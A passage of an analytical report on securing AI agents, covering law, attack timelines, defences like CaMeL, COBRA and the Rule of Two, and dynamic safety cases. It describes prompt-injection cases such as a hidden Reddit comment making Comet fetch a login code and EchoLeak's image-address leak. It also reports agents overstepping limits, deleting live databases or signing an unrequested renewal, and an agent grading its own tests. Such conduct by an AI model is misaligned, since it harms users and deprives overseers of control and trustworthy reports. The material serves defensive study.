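The most practical reply to the pacing problem is that some existing laws already apply to agents. Data-protection law, for example, applies to an agent that reads personal email from its first day of use, whatever its application form. On 18 February 2026, Spain's data-protection authority published a 71-page document on how this law applies to agents. According to Nannini and colleagues' summary, an organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains responsible for how the agent handles personal data, even when the agent chooses the individual steps.

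The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also fits the security problem better than the AI Act's risk classes do, because it requires appropriate security wherever an organisation processes personal data. An organisation that connects an agent to customer complaints therefore has a duty to protect them. But "appropriate" leaves much open, since the regulation doesn't specify how many attacks a tester should try or how often.

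Computer-misuse law also applies to new AI applications immediately, but courts still have to decide how. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Perplexity over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that a US appeals court overturned the injunction in August. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems.

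That reasoning is simple as long as the user is in control. In Brave's demonstration, a hidden instruction in a Reddit comment made Comet fetch a login code from the user's email. It would be odd to say the user had accessed anything for that purpose. The person who wrote the comment is the more natural defendant, but the victim may never identify them.

Product rules cover some of the remaining cases. The EU's revised product liability law expressly includes software, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software with digital connections generally, including many agents that are not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues point out that because the Act concerns cybersecurity, it can require protection against attackers but not against an agent that deletes a database by mistake. They find that no EU law requires makers to prevent such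 harm if the agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product.

The European Commission accepts that existing law gives some protection but considers it insufficient for the problems specific to AI. On security, general law gives victims someone to complain to, often immediately, but it gives developers less guidance on what to test before release. A liability case may also end years after the product has changed.

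Most of those who replied to NIST took a middle position. Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed more than 80 substantive filings and found that the most common request was to extend existing frameworks to cover agents instead of building a new system. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were among those who asked for this.

Many of the filings came from companies and trade associations that would have to follow any new rules, so it is unsurprising that they preferred familiar ones. But they didn't necessarily think the existing frameworks were good enough. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that the federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using legitimate access. Under such definitions, the deletion of PocketOS's database might not count as an incident.

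New laws can also fail to address this problem. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which has an article on software that makes purchases for consumers. Users could choose to confirm every purchase, only some or none. An agent whose maker earns a commission from the seller would always have to ask for confirmation. Yet William Fry notes that the ban on manipulative design protects consumers from deceptive interfaces but does not mention sellers who hide instructions for the agent on a product page. Researchers had published that kind of attack more than three years earlier.

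### How long each form waited

Delays are easiest to compare for four forms whose launch and first published attack have fairly clear dates. OpenClaw represents personal agents, and Comet represents AI browsers. The last column uses the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems because the earlier transparency duties do not prevent attacks. Figures in brackets are calendar months since launch.

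| Form | Launch | First published attack | First official guidance | First binding AI Act rule on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plug-ins | March 2023 | May 2023 (2) | July 2023 (4): German warning about indirect prompt injection | None before OpenAI withdrew plug-ins in 2024 |
| MCP | November 2024 | April 2025 (5) | January 2026 (14): Singapore's agent framework | December 2027 (37), for high-risk uses only |
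| AI browsers | July 2025 | August 2025 (1) | January 2026 (6): Singapore's agent framework | December 2027 (29), for high-risk uses only |
| Personal agents | November 2025 | January 2026 (2) | February 2026 (3): China's warning about OpenClaw | December 2027 (25), for high-risk uses only |

Attacks appeared within five months in every case. Official guidance came one to nine months after the first attack, and came fastest when an agency warned of a specific danger. The numbers in the last column shrink because the same EU date applies to all three forms and the newer ones appeared closer to it, not because the EU is getting faster.

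The guidance column depends on what counts as guidance. NIST's revised taxonomy of attacks, published in March 2025, has a section on agents. Including it would cut the gap for MCP from 14 months to four and would put official guidance before the launches of Comet and OpenClaw. But a taxonomy gives the operator of an MCP server little practical help, and Singapore's framework is also about agents in general, not browsers or connectors. Other agencies may have published relevant advice earlier, which would shorten the gaps further.

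The Cyber Resilience Act could also bring binding rules sooner. As adopted, it requires makers from 11 September 2026 to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. However, Nannini and colleagues report that the European group writing the supporting standard for browsers left out those with built-in agents. Makers of these browsers, which can read a user's email and type into other websites, will have to work out how to comply without the detailed standard that makers of ordinary browsers will have.

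## Security limits that hold across application forms

Developers can limit what an AI application does without waiting for a law or an official standard. One proposal is to assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and to use ordinary software to restrict what can happen next. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement, Steve Wilson describes this as "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around it.

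A limit enforced outside the model can survive changes to the product. If a company's mail server blocks an assistant's messages to outsiders, it blocks them no matter which model wrote them or how an attacker persuaded that model. This remains true when the assistant becomes an agent, as long as every message still goes through that server. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) makes the more general point that fixed rules outside the model protect equally well no matter how easily the model is fooled, while the protection from guardrails varies with the model.

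### Instructions to the model and checks in code

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a small task. They put three secrets, such as a database access ID, into the system prompt of a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second system running the same model tried to extract them. It sent ten attacks per round, kept the five that had revealed the most, and rewrote them for the next round.

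The team tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret, and counted a score of 0.9 as a critical leak.

| Defence | Rounds until a critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Filter on the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
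| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on the model's answers | None in 500 |
| All of these defences together | None in 500 |
| All except the filter on answers | None in 500, but 23 minor leaks |

Every defence that relied on the model alone eventually broke. The output filter, a few lines of application code that block any answer containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in what Deep and colleagues give as 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.)

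The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it sounds because the scoring program counted a leak only if an answer contained exact text from the system prompt, which is what the filter blocks. An answer that spelled out a secret letter by letter could have passed the filter without being counted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also work partly for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

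The task was narrow in other ways too. Each attack was a single message from the user, so the test did not cover indirect injection, tools or longer conversations. The filter had a short list of exact strings to look for. An email assistant has no such list, because almost any sentence in the mailbox could be confidential, and the assistant has to repeat some of them to do its job.

Among the other defences, placing security rules at both ends of the prompt looked strong after 25 rounds, with a worst score of 0.05, but the worst score had reached 0.95 by round 277. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt. This is simpler and needs no filter, because a model can't reveal a password it was never given.

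### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies this old principle to agents. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent has access to the payment system, and the supplier and amount may be permitted. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Its permissions should therefore depend on its task as well as the systems it can reach.

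Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft can do harm. When a task begins, the agent receives a token tied to that task and exchanges it for credentials that work on one system and soon expire. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate steps, because a token the agent has already passed to another service may still work.

The third measure is independent approval of consequential actions, such as sending money, changing records or contacting customers. The person approving should see the proposed effect, the affected record and the destination, because they can judge little from the name of a familiar service alone. A coding agent, for example, might propose a fix freely but need approval to merge it into the product.

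An agent's earlier steps can be unsafe even if a person must approve its final output. An agent that drafts replies to customers may have read confidential records before anyone sees the draft, and the data could leak through a channel other than the reply. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the lethal trifecta and turns these ideas into a test for a whole application. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session". The table lists the properties in Meta's words and applies them to an assistant that summarises and answers email.

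| Property | In the email assistant | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| [A] "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" | It reads messages from strangers | Process mail only from trusted senders, which leaves [BC] |
| [B] "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" | It searches the user's inbox | Run it in a test environment with no real mail, which leaves [AC] |
| [C] "An agent can change state or communicate externally" | It sends replies | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft, which leaves [AB] |

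An agent that needs all three without starting a new session with an empty context should not act autonomously. Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For instance, it could browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

An email assistant limited to [AC] is of little use because it can't see the user's mail. [BC] is useful but fragile, since a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message. [AB] is therefore the most practical choice, but a developer who adopts it has to find every way the assistant could communicate. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot sent no email, and the data leaked through the address of an image. Meta's example of a travel assistant includes a rule that would help here, which bars the assistant from opening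 web addresses it has composed itself.

Property [C] is broader than the corresponding part of the trifecta, since it also covers changes such as deleting files.

Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and an OWASP contributor, objects that research has already shown attacks working with only two of the properties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports the remark without identifying the research. One example is Bing Chat's false summaries in 2023, which needed no access to private data. Meta accepts that the rule does not prevent such lower-impact harm and claims only that the rule avoids the worst consequences of prompt injection.

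Meta states that the rule does not cover mistakes an agent makes without an attacker, which is a more serious gap. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted material. Replit's agent had much the same access when it deleted a live database. A [BC] agent therefore still needs separate limits on what it can delete.

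### How CaMeL works

The Rule of Two would have a person check messages to unfamiliar recipients, because nobody knows whether a stranger's text influenced them. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tracks that influence. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

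1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: get the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as coming from an untrusted source.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter gives the address the same label, because it came from the email.
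4. Before sending, the interpreter compares the label and the address with a security policy. If the user's policy lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the email. The attacker can still make that model return the wrong address. Willison's 2023 proposal for two separate models had this flaw, and CaMeL's labels are meant to fix it. The labels also record where each value came from when the program uses it, information that Norm Hardy's compiler lacked.

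Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI. He has some stake in it because it builds on his idea, but independent tests support part of his claim. *SecureClaw*, a paper on a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL.

### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks under its strict policy. In the *SecureClaw* (2026) rerun, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

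The difference may partly reflect how each team set up the test. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, explains that CaMeL's planner must know the format of a tool's result before the tool returns it. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, but CaMeL's developers added it for their own tests. A company that connects poorly documented tools could therefore get a result closer to the lower figure.

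Misleading data is harder to stop than injected instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested both on agents running GPT-5.2. Injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time with no extra defence and at most 0.7% of the time under any defence. Misleading data planted by attackers succeeded 23.1% of the time against the CaMeL defence with its normal policies.

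A program can also leak information without breaking a rule. If it repeats a harmless web request once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the requests learns the number. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is complete, and that CaMeL's developers consider one an important next step.

### Extending CaMeL to agents that use a screen

CaMeL writes its program before it sees any outside data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that click through websites, where it seems impossible, by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. One branch might close a cookie notice, and another might log in. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo.

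The design completed 57% of one set of 109 tasks when it had five attempts at each, but only 28% on the first attempt. It also has its own weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, so the agent follows its prepared steps for closing the notice and clicks on the advertisement. The attacker does this without giving the agent any instructions or making it leave its plan.

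*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that these attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the basic two-model design. The paper's improved system, COBRA, also sets in advance which sites, tools and values each branch may use. Software outside the models checks every web request and MCP call against those limits. None of the attacks in the paper's test succeeded against COBRA.

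The protection depends on how precisely the limits describe a website. In another test, COBRA first had only a list of sites the agent could visit, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. Once it also had a list of each site's operations, it blocked all 14. It could then allow a comment the user had requested on a software project but block an attempt to add a new access key. Few site operators may want to publish such lists, and someone has to update them when a site changes.

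COBRA also completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent running the same model. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and up to five attempts allowed, the completion rate on 361 computer tasks fell from 51.0% to 38.8%. Zingrillo and colleagues report a gain when GPT-5 plans for a much smaller model, but they compare the pair with the small model alone.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Each of these designs has its own software for checking actions, so a company with several kinds of agent may have to write the same rule several times. Fogel (2026) describes an agent that starts in a code editor, calls an MCP server, runs in a build system and writes to an online application. The agent's identity may change at each step, and the controls from one step do not carry over to the next.

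The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to make security limits hold across application forms. Callahan reports that the security company Zenity developed it and then donated it to OWASP. The first public version, 0.1.0, appeared as open-source software on 27 May 2026. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes two main parts, hooks and policies. Agent platforms provide the hooks, which are fixed points in an agent's work where outside software can inspect or stop it. Companies write the policies, which run at those hooks and can move from one agent platform to another.

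A company could, for instance, write one rule that no agent may send customer records outside the company, and apply it to both an email assistant and a coding agent. OWASP also wants agents to be inspectable and traceable, so that a company can find out what an agent could access, what it did and why.

The standard covers where a check runs, but the company still has to write a good rule. A hook also has no effect on an action that the platform carries out without calling it. Pillar, where Fogel works, is a founding contributor and sells AI security products, as does Zenity, so practical tests by others would be valuable. Agreement on one standard is also uncertain, because Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification with a similar purpose and the same abbreviation.

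### Broad tasks need broad permissions

Strict limits work best when the developer knows what the agent will have to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper whose secure designs deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". But people buy general work agents because they can take on almost any task.

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. If a user tells an assistant to deal with the requests in an inbox, the necessary steps are in the emails, many of which come from strangers. The planner has to read the emails to write the plan, which exposes it to prompt injection.

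*Bounded Agents* (2026) found that strict permission limits reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when the agent could ask for approval. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* finds that useful work fails mainly because policies leave out legitimate actions, so better rules could recover some of the loss. But a large company may have hundreds of connected services, each with rules that someone must write and maintain.

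### People approve by habit

Asking the user for approval recovers some of the lost tasks, but each extra request makes the user less likely to read carefully. Willison warns that people who see constant requests start saying yes to everything. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Meta also lists blindly confirming a warning as a way the Rule of Two can fail.

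Attackers can exploit this by triggering many requests. Suppose a user wrongly approves a harmful request 2% of the time. After 100 such requests, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* proposes an approval budget, a fixed limit on approval requests that software enforces. With a budget of five requests, the chance in this example falls to about 10%. Fatigue would raise the first figure, because the error rate would rise as the requests continued. Once an attacker has used up the budget, however, legitimate requests may have to wait. The paper also finds that human approval helps only when fixed rules have already blocked the clearly forbidden actions.

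Another solution is to ask users for approval less often. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an agent read non-sensitive data freely, requiring a quick confirmation for some changes to the user's own files, and reserving strict approval for irreversible or external actions. They predict that this would let CaMeL complete more tasks, but they did not measure it. Labels like CaMeL's can also reduce requests, because an agent need not ask about an action that no untrusted data has influenced. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that even basic tracking of untrusted data lets agents do significantly more without approval, without completing fewer tasks.

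### A new connector can reopen a closed path

An email assistant in the [BC] configuration can search the inbox and send replies, but it reads mail only from trusted colleagues. If its user connects it to the customer complaints service from the earlier example, it gains property [A] and so has all three properties, although nobody changed the rules for email.

An update to an existing connector can do the same. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may later gain the ability to change records. It advises companies to keep new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them, and to test tools in combination. COBRA automates part of this by storing a hash of every approved tool description and stopping if a description changes.

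The hash, like any fingerprint of a description, does not cover what the server does with a request. In 13 of 1,223 tool-poisoning cases, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one, and only the server's hidden response differed. COBRA's checks are also limited to web requests and MCP calls. An email program that uses its own protocol, or a desktop application that writes directly to disk, bypasses both, so a developer would have to build a new check before connecting an agent to either one.

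## Safety arguments that are revised when the application changes

When a developer connects an agent to something new, someone has to decide which earlier conclusions about the agent's security still hold. This is much easier if the developer has a safety case, which records each conclusion and what it depends on.

### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this assistant cannot send email without approval". Evidence consists of facts that bear on the claim, usually test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim and normally relies on assumptions about the system and its surroundings.

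Consider a company's email assistant that reads a user's mailbox, including messages from strangers, and drafts replies. The main claim is that an outsider can't use it to get private data out of the company. Four smaller claims support this:

1. The assistant can't send a reply until the user approves it. Testers confirmed that the mail server rejects unapproved messages.
2. The assistant can't leak data through images or links. Testers confirmed that the software displaying its answers removes both.
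3. The assistant can't open other employees' mailboxes. An administrator checked its permissions.
4. An instruction hidden in an email produces a harmful draft less than 1% of the time. Testers made 299 attempts and none succeeded.

The number 299 comes from a standard formula that the independent researcher Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, uses for tests without a single failure. At 95% confidence, the true rate is at most

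$$1 - 0.05^{1/299} \approx 1\%.$$

This holds only if the attempts are independent and typical of what the product will face, so it says little about an adaptive attacker.

The argument also rests on the assumptions that text from outsiders reaches the assistant only by email and that the assistant can affect things outside the mailbox only by sending a reply.

### Why the traditional kind needs a stable product

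Safety cases come from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. Engineers there work from a precise specification and look for hazards systematically, for example by tracing a possible accident back to the faults that could cause it. Lee and colleagues explain that once engineers have validated the system, the justification largely stands until the next design change or certification.

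A company that builds an email assistant on another company's model can't count on this. The supplier may update the model without notice, which could make claim 4 false even though the company has changed nothing. Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after training, so they can't list every hazard in advance.

Most published work does not yet address this problem. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, a few of them not specifically about AI, and found that at most about 10% linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approval of an agentic system can't be a one-time decision.

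### How a dynamic safety case works

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). As Lee and colleagues summarise it, the developer connects claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and uses partly automated software to revise the argument over time. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. The developer records the evidence, assumptions and system components behind each claim.
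2. The developer chooses indicators and sets a limit for each.
3. If someone changes a listed component, or an indicator crosses its limit, the software reopens every claim that depends on it.
4. People rerun the tests or rewrite the argument, and a responsible person decides whether the product can stay in use.

For the email assistant, one indicator could be the share of drafts addressed to someone outside the original conversation. Suppose this is normally 2 in 10,000 and the limit is 5. If the supplier updates the model without announcing it and the figure rises to 9, claim 4 reopens even though the company has recorded no change.

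Indicators are much less likely to reveal a single targeted attack. An attacker could steal valuable data with one email like the one in EchoLeak and hardly affect an average over 10,000 drafts. The developer therefore needs to reopen claims when a component changes, without waiting for an attack, as well as when a measurement looks wrong.

### The assistant gains a calendar connector

The company now adds a connector that lets the assistant read the user's calendar, create events and invite guests, which makes both assumptions false. Outsiders can also reach the assistant through invitations, the route that Nassi and colleagues used against Google's Gemini. The calendar service emails invitations to guests by itself, so private text in an event description can reach an outsider without passing the mail server's approval check.

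| Claim | Status with the connector | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replies need approval | Survives, but no longer covers every way out | Build and test an approval check for invitations |
| 2. No leaks through images or links | Survives if the same software displays calendar text | Confirm that it does |
| 3. No access to other mailboxes | Survives, but does not cover shared calendars | Check calendar permissions and add a claim about them |
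| 4. Hidden instructions succeed less than 1% of the time | No longer supported | Rerun the attack tests with emails and invitations |

Claim 1 is the easiest to misjudge. The main claim no longer follows from it, because there is now a second way to send data out. But the mail server would still pass the same test, so a reviewer who looked only for failed tests would miss the problem.

The attack tests take the most work. The connector raises the number of attack paths from one to four, because either of two untrusted sources could now lead to either of two outward actions. At 299 attempts per path, the three new paths need 897. The testers should also repeat the original 299, since the connector's tool descriptions add text to the model's input and could change how it handles email. The total is 1,196 attempts.

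Srivastava proposes a rule for deciding how much evidence a change affects. Each piece of evidence has a list of the components it depends on, and the developer grades both the dependence and the size of the change:

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

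"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the old result can support the existing approval until a deadline, but can't justify giving the system more authority. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports its claim, which becomes unresolved.

The attack tests depend critically on the assistant's tools. Adding a connector that can contact outsiders is a major change to those tools, so the old test result is invalid. The mailbox permissions depend only slightly on the connector and need a review.

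These outcomes are reliable only if the grades are accurate. A team in a hurry could grade the connector as a minor change and its link to the attack tests as merely relevant, and the table would then require a review instead of 1,196 attempts. Srivastava presents the table's entries as illustrative defaults and has not validated them.

### Who may approve the release

Srivastava's rules require every approval to have a named approver, a date and an expiry date. Where serious harm is possible, the approver can't be the person responsible for the evaluation or the business owner, and the evidence can't come only from the team that built the system. So the product manager who wants the calendar connector couldn't approve it, but the company's head of security could.

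In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) adds that people must decide in advance what an agent may do and which actions need prior review. The agent works within that policy but must not write it.

The approver needs to see what the decision covers. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends keeping the assurance argument in numbered versions, each with its evidence, assumptions, approved scope, owners and the conditions that would invalidate it. The version for the connector would show that two assumptions no longer applied and that the company had added checks in their place.

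The company could also release a read-only version of the connector first. That version couldn't create events, which would close two of the three new paths. In the third, an invitation could still influence a reply, but the user would have to approve the reply.

Offering the full connector to 5% of employees would be a much weaker restriction. Fewer people could become victims, but every attack path would stay open against those who had the connector. Srivastava requires a restriction to block the dangerous path itself, using a control outside the model that testers have shown to work. Testers would also need to test user approval separately, for example by adding harmful drafts to people's normal work and counting how many they stop.

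### What people have tried

Lee and colleagues provide a reusable template for safety arguments about systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. To support this claim, the developer shows that the team followed its change procedure, that the new version did no worse than the old one in safety tests, and that the indicators are within their limits.

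Dykstra's October 2026 proposal is aimed at agents and puts more weight on assumptions. The developer attaches assumptions to the claims they support and keeps a register of unknowns, such as untested inputs. An unresolved entry can limit what the agent may do. Dykstra calls the proposal a framework, not a completed method.

None of the four proposals has had a published trial on a real product that changed during the trial:

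| Proposal | Main addition | What its developers tried |
|---|---|---|
| Cârlan and colleagues | Live measurements linked to claims | A demonstration on a safety-case template for cyber risks |
| Lee and colleagues | Reusable templates | One government pilot, using a different template from the one for updates |
| Dykstra | Tracked assumptions and a register of unknowns | Three hypothetical examples |
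| Srivastava | Rules for when evidence lapses | One invented example, an agent that issues refunds |

The government pilot used GPT-4o to replace one of two people who score bids for public contracts. Bids have no correct scores to compare with, so Lee and colleagues claimed only that the new arrangement was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the pairs with an AI reviewer were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The team had set a limit of 5%.

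This is weak evidence for replacing a reviewer. If the rates count bids, the difference is less than half a bid. The limit was also loose, since an AI reviewer with a rate of 4.9% would have passed despite being less consistent than the human reviewers. The claim also covers safety and fairness, but the only figures reported are for consistency. A bidder could hide an instruction to the model in its documents, like the applicant who hides one in a CV, and the fact that two reviewers usually agree is no evidence that this would fail.

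*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds a similar gap in monitoring research. Most papers offer a safeguard for one part of a system, but few connect the original requirements to records from live use and to evidence an auditor could check.

### Approving medical software changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a related idea for medical devices. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company that makes AI-enabled medical software can ask for approval of future changes when it first applies to sell the product. The FDA finalised the guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025.

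Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the maker can then carry out those changes without a new marketing application. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* makes clear that this applies only to changes the plan covers. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe three things:

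- the changes the maker intends to make
- how it will develop, validate and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

For instance, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan could specify which scans to use, how accurate the retrained program must be and what happens if it falls short. The EU AI Act's rule on "substantial modification" makes a similar allowance.

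A company could write the same kind of plan for its email assistant. It might approve in advance any connector that only reads data, if 299 attacks on each new path all fail. The read-only calendar connector would qualify if it passed this test, but the version that invites guests would need a new decision.

The main advantage of such a plan is that the maker commits to its tests and pass marks before it has a result to defend. The main limitation is that the plan can cover only changes the maker foresees and controls. A device maker decides when to retrain its own program, but a company whose application uses a remote MCP server does not control when that server changes.

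There is little evidence of how the plans work in practice, and no readily available figures on how many devices use one or how often an update made under one has caused harm. The FDA's experience is therefore better evidence that a regulator will accept advance approval than that it keeps products safe.

### Cost and wishful arguments

A careful review of a safety case can take months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total, and completed only one round of comments. If a product changed every month, repeating that review for each version would take four full-time reviewers.

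An email assistant doesn't need a review designed for severe harm, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends matching the effort to the risk. A record of dependencies also saves work, because three of the four original claims about the email assistant need only short checks after the change. But keeping the record up to date takes work too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that constant live data can overwhelm the people maintaining a safety case, and that the standards and tools for automating the work are still missing.

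Developers may also write a safety case to justify a release they already want. Barrett and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias, and they find weak support for an important premise in Google DeepMind's argument, that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. Their counterexample is the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software release in 2012 sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million without anyone having to hide anything.

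The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in the argument included tools and long-term memory. If it did not, adding a tool would change the system people used without formally affecting the argument. The argument also lacked a description of the observations that would invalidate it. Google DeepMind may have meant it only as research, since it was unclear whether the company had relied on it to release the model. The reviewers did praise the argument for being unusually explicit.

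They propose that outside reviewers start by trying to show that the system is unsafe. For the email assistant, a reviewer might write a short counter-argument in which an outsider's invitation makes the assistant copy contract terms into an event and invite the outsider to it. Working through this scenario would reveal the unprotected route for data to leave, even if the developer had never written down the assumption behind it.

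### Missed changes and unchecked evidence

A trigger works only for a dependency that someone has recorded. Under Srivastava's rules, evidence that lists no dependencies must be retested after any change larger than a patch. But if the developer of the email assistant lists the model and the prompt and forgets the tools, the attack tests will still look valid after the developer adds the calendar connector.

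Dykstra suggests checking for such gaps by making changes on purpose. An auditor could alter a tool's permissions, edit a prompt or switch off some monitoring, then measure how long the organisation takes to identify the affected claims. Dykstra calls this delay "invalidation latency". If the organisation takes three days to identify them after an auditor adds a connector to a test copy, it could run the real assistant on an outdated argument for just as long. The method depends on the auditor thinking of the right changes.

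Small changes can also add up without setting off any trigger, a problem that Srivastava's rules leave open. Suppose hidden instructions succeed 0.4% of the time and each of 30 small updates raises the rate by 3% of its current value:

$$0.4\% \times 1.03^{30} \approx 0.97\%.$$

The rate has more than doubled, but no single update made a visible difference. A developer using Lee and colleagues' template could miss this by comparing each version only with the one before and looking for a statistically significant decline. The drift would be easier to detect if the developer also compared each version with the last one that was fully assessed. Srivastava suggests limiting the total change allowed before a new assessment.

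Automation makes frequent updates practical, but it can produce evidence that nobody examines. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested language models as reviewers of safety arguments and found that they could be effective assistants, with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 performing best. But it concluded that a person must stay involved.

The risk is greater when the same agent does the work and checks it. A coding agent could write the calendar connector and its tests, run them and report that they passed. Dykstra calls this self-attestation and points out that a second model with the same prompts, tools and data adds little independence. The company would learn more from attack tests that existed before the connector. Someone outside the project would adapt them to calendar invitations, and they would be stored where the agent can't edit them.

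## Repeated testing, incident reports and outside audits

An outside test is only as current as the attacks it used and the version it examined. To renew it, someone can invite new attackers, bring the auditor back or learn from incidents elsewhere. The main schemes differ in what starts a new round and how much the public gets to read:

| Scheme | Who does the work | What starts a new round | What comes out |
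|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's injection competition | Members of the public, for prizes | The organiser's calendar | Scenarios, scoring software and a small sample of attacks |
| AIUC-1, a private certification for agents | An auditor the vendor picks, plus the scheme's own testers | The calendar: tests every quarter, an audit every year | A certificate, and test results that buyers have to ask for |
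| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's maker | Attackers exploit a flaw | Reports to authorities and warnings to affected users |
| Illinois incident reports | The model's developer | A "critical safety incident" | Confidential reports, and anonymised yearly totals from 2029 |
| Illinois audits | An auditor the developer hires | The calendar: every year from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
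| California's SB 813 | Auditors the state designates | A company's own decision to hire one | Yearly reports on the auditors' methods and funding |

### Competitions and bug bounties

The security company Gray Swan ran the competition in which attackers beat each of the 13 models at least once. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, announced that the company would repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. It has since run rounds more often than quarterly. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026, four of them between April and August.

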